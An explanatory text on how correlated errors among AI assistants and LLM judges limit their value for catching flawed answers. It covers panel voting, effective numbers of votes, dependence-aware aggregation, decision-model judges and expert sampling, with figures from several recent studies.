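A developer who compares assistants by the total number of errors they catch may choose the wrong one. In the example of the 200 flawed answers, the first assistant flags 80 per cent of slips and 5 per cent of blind-spot errors. Suppose an assistant from another family flags 45 per cent of slips and 35 per cent of blind-spot errors. It flags 80 errors in total, compared with 85 for the first assistant. The labeller again catches 30 per cent of the errors that the assistant doesn't flag.

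| Help | Slips that survive | Blind-spot errors that survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 14 | 66.5 | 80.5 |
| Different assistant | 38.5 | 45.5 | 84 |
| First assistant and a copy of it | 2.8 | 63.2 | 66 |
| First assistant and the different one | 7.7 | 43.2 | 50.9 |

Alone, the different assistant leaves 3.5 more errors in total than the first but 21 fewer from the blind spot. Adding it to the first assistant removes far more errors than adding a copy of the first. The last two rows assume that the two assistants' misses are independent within each kind of error. This assumption hardly affects the blind-spot figure when the different assistant is added, because the first assistant flags only 5 of the 100 blind-spot errors. Between 42 and 45.5 of those errors survive, however much the two assistants' flags overlap.

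The labeller might check even less carefully when two assistants raise no objection. If she caught only 10 per cent of the unflagged errors, about 56 blind-spot errors would remain, still fewer than the 70 that remain without any help. But she would also have to deal with two sets of false criticisms. The example assumes that the second assistant can recognise 35 per cent of the blind-spot errors, a figure that a developer would have to measure.

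### How many votes a panel is worth

With more than two models, a developer may let them vote. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation φ, the average of k votes varies as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. This is the panel's *effective number of votes*. It equals k if φ is zero. If φ is 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 votes, and no number of judges is worth more than two. In general, the limit is 1/φ.

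*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated this number for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models took tests of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers.

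| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on about 29 of them. Choosing judges from different companies would not have helped much. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When the judges reasoned before answering, their errors became more correlated.

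Some of these errors may be defensible answers. For the first three tests, the reference label was the most common answer among 100 people, and a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most. If the models all chose a defensible minority answer, it counts as a shared mistake. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes, so disputed labels probably don't explain most of the low number, though they explain part of it.

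Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers, which is closer to labelling. They built ten judges from five small open models, each with two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 on RewardBench, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. The errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. This fits the invented example, in which the weaker assistant has different gaps.

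As on the leaderboards, wrong reference labels could inflate the figure for the frontier judges, each of which made only about 32 errors. Suppose 12 of the 400 reference labels are wrong, all three judges choose the truly better answer on those pairs, and their other 20 errors are independent. The recorded correlation would still be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10 per cent of the labels for the small models and found little change, but this is weak evidence about the frontier judges because the small models make many more errors of their own.

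Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves, at 93.3 per cent. The small models made different errors from the frontier models, but they made many of them, and each small model's vote counted as much as a frontier model's.

Voting is also a poor way to use an assistant that catches what others miss. If the first assistant, its copy and the different assistant vote on whether an answer is flawed, at least two must flag an error. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, a majority would flag fewer than 4 per cent of blind-spot errors. If the labeller instead sees every objection, she gets a valid flag for 41 per cent of those errors, but she also sees every false criticism, most of which a majority vote would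 remove.

### Why panels sometimes win

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. According to Kohli, these panels outperformed single large judges on six data sets. Kohli adds that the comparison was with the average individual judge, while the newer study also looks at the best one.

Both results can hold for the same panel. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy on the MNLI items. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, which was 4.5 points above that average and roughly equal to the best judge's score. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may therefore do well to use a panel. Finding the best judge requires items with trusted labels, and the ranking may change with the task.

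The effective number of votes cannot be the only basis for the choice, because it measures variance and does not predict accuracy. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which a subgroup of judges increasingly failed together. As the majority's decisions became less reliable, the correlation among all the votes fell, so the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

### Counting agreement differently

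A majority vote counts two judges who always agree as two pieces of evidence. A better rule would account for their dependence, and sometimes the pattern of agreement is more informative than the number of votes. Suppose half of all answers are flawed and two related judges assess each one. When an answer is sound, both call it sound 20 per cent of the time and they split 80 per cent of the time. When it is flawed, both call it sound 40 per cent of the time, both call it flawed 50 per cent of the time, and they split 10 per cent of the time. Each judge's verdict is somewhat informative on its own, yet if both call an answer sound, it is twice as likely to be flawed as sound.

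*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a method that can use such patterns. An Ising model describes how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. In the most flexible version, this can depend on whether an item's true label is "yes" or "no". The method doesn't need to be given the true labels, because it alternates between estimating them from the votes and adjusting the model to fit those estimates.

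| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Flexible Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary factually correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

These are large improvements over voting with the same ten judges. However, about half of the summaries were correct, so the simple majority did little better than a coin toss on that task and is a weak baseline. The main results also omit the best single judge, which was hard to beat in Kohli's tests. On a conference poster about the method, Balasubramanian and colleagues report that judges from the same company usually depended on each other more than judges from different companies did. DeepSeek's two models were an exception on summaries.

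Other attempts were less successful. Kohli measured how far the panel's accuracy fell short of what independent judges would have achieved. Estimating each judge's reliability from the votes, or weighting judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11 per cent of that gap. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21 per cent on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Hossain and colleagues found no rule based on shared errors that consistently beat a majority vote.

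The results may differ because most of Kohli's methods assume that judges err independently once the true label is fixed, an assumption the Ising model drops. The tasks also differed, and nobody has compared all of these methods on the same judgments.

Even the best rule for combining judges' votes has only those votes as input. If all the judges accept a flawed answer because they share a blind spot, their votes look the same as they would for a sound answer. A rule can learn to give unanimous approval less weight in general, but it cannot separate the flawed answers from the sound ones among those approved unanimously.

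### Judges with another design

A checker might make different errors if it works differently from a chatbot. *Decision models*, for example, give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, which humans had also judged.

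The study took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 errors per model, and checked how the three language models had answered the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answers in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0 per cent, compared with an expected 50.3 per cent if their errors had been independent. They repeated the Decider's wrong answers in 86.5 per cent of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9 per cent. The companies' more expensive models also repeated most of these errors.

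This matters when a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better judge, which is a common way to save money. The second judge never receives the cases where the first was confident but wrong, and would have repeated most of those errors anyway. Such combinations cut costs, but with the fast language models as second judges, they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold on the test data.

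The two decision models may be more similar to language models than their output suggests. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is related to one of the judges in the comparison. TypeSafe does not disclose Jev's training data.

The human labels are again uncertain. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the models' instructions left out. The 96 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often the judges share real mistakes, but the study is still good evidence that a new output format does not by itself make a judge independent.

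### Tests, proofs and documents

Some checks do not depend on a model's opinion of an answer. If a program crashes or prints the wrong total when a developer runs it, it has failed regardless of how the assistant judges the code. But someone has to decide what the right total is. If the trained model or a related model misreads the task and then writes the tests, the expected results will contain the same mistake and the faulty program will pass. Tests that a person wrote from the original task avoid this problem, though they cover only the cases that person thought of.

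A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so it rejects an invalid step however convincing it sounds. But most questions arrive in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into the formal one. Suppose the task is to prove that for every whole number there is a larger prime, and the model translates this as "for some whole number there is a larger prime". The checker will accept a valid proof of this much weaker claim, and an assistant that misreads the task in the same way will not catch the error.

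Document search is the obvious remedy for ignorance because it can supply facts that neither model knows. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, search results also misled raters less than the assistant's verdicts did. But search fails if nobody looks up the doubtful claim, or if the documents contain the same mistake, as in the example of the website with the wrong dose.

Finding more documents also doesn't help a model that misreads the one it has. The model that put the bridge's reopening in March already had the article. A simple program could list every date in the article, with its sentence, next to the dates in the summary. The labeller would then see "May 2021" beside "March 2021" even if neither model noticed a problem.

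A critic trained on planted errors is still a language model, often one related to the model being trained. Training can teach it to look for faults it used to ignore, or to use knowledge it already has. Training is less likely to supply missing knowledge, and, as with CriticGPT, the critic may still miss errors that are rare among the planted ones. Developers must find examples of a blind spot before they can target it with this training.

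### A random sample for unaided experts

Experts can find errors that both models miss by labelling a random sample of the trained model's answers without help from a model. The sample has to be random because a sample of answers that people complained about would leave out the errors nobody noticed.

Suppose experts examine 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find errors in 200. The assistant then checks the same answers and flags 100.

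| | Assistant flags it | Assistant does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find an error | 85 | 115 | 200 |
| Experts find no error | 15 | 785 | 800 |

The assistant missed 115 of the 200 errors that the experts found in the trained model's answers, an estimated miss rate of 57.5 per cent with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the experts had found only 50 errors, the margin would be about 14 points. The more reliable the trained model is, the more answers the experts have to read to get an equally precise estimate. The assistant also falsely criticised 15 of the 800 correct answers, or about 2 per cent.

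The developer can have the trained model check the 200 flawed answers several times to separate slips from likely blind-spot errors. Comparing the assistant's miss rates on the two groups shows whether it misses the same errors as the trained model. Ordinary labellers can also judge the 1,000 answers with the assistant's help, which shows how many of the 115 unflagged errors they catch.

The assistant's rate of agreement with the experts is a poor substitute for its miss rate. In the table, they agree on 870 answers, or 87 per cent. An assistant that approved every answer would miss every error and still agree with the experts on 80 per cent.

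Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may want to stretch them by using the assistant's verdicts on many more answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how far this can go when the aim is to measure a model's overall error rate. The basic method corrects the assistant's count:

error rate = share flagged in the large set + (share flawed − share flagged in the expert sample)

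If the assistant flags 9 per cent of 100,000 further answers, the estimate is 9 + (20 − 10), or 19 per cent. This estimate is right on average even if the assistant is badly biased, because the experts' sample measures the bias. An improved version of the method gives the assistant's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

The saving in expert labels depends on the correlation ρ between the assistant's verdicts and the experts'. An unbiased method that uses only these verdicts can multiply the effective size of the expert sample by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ² is 0.29, so 1,000 expert labels have an effective size of at most about 1,400.

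Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor cannot exceed 2 if the assistant agrees with the experts no more often than the trained model is right. So if a developer's best available assistant is no better than the model it checks, the developer can save at most half of the expert labels, however many verdicts the assistant gives. In their tests on real models, larger savings were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

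Experts also miss errors, and they may miss the same ones as the assistant. Suppose the table gives the true error counts for the 1,000 answers, but the experts overlook a fifth of the errors the assistant missed and none of those it caught. They would record 177 errors, 92 of them missed by the assistant, and the estimated miss rate would fall from 57.5 to 52 per cent. More time, better sources and a second expert would reduce this bias. But if the experts all learned the wrong dose from the same website as the models, the estimate would not include that error.
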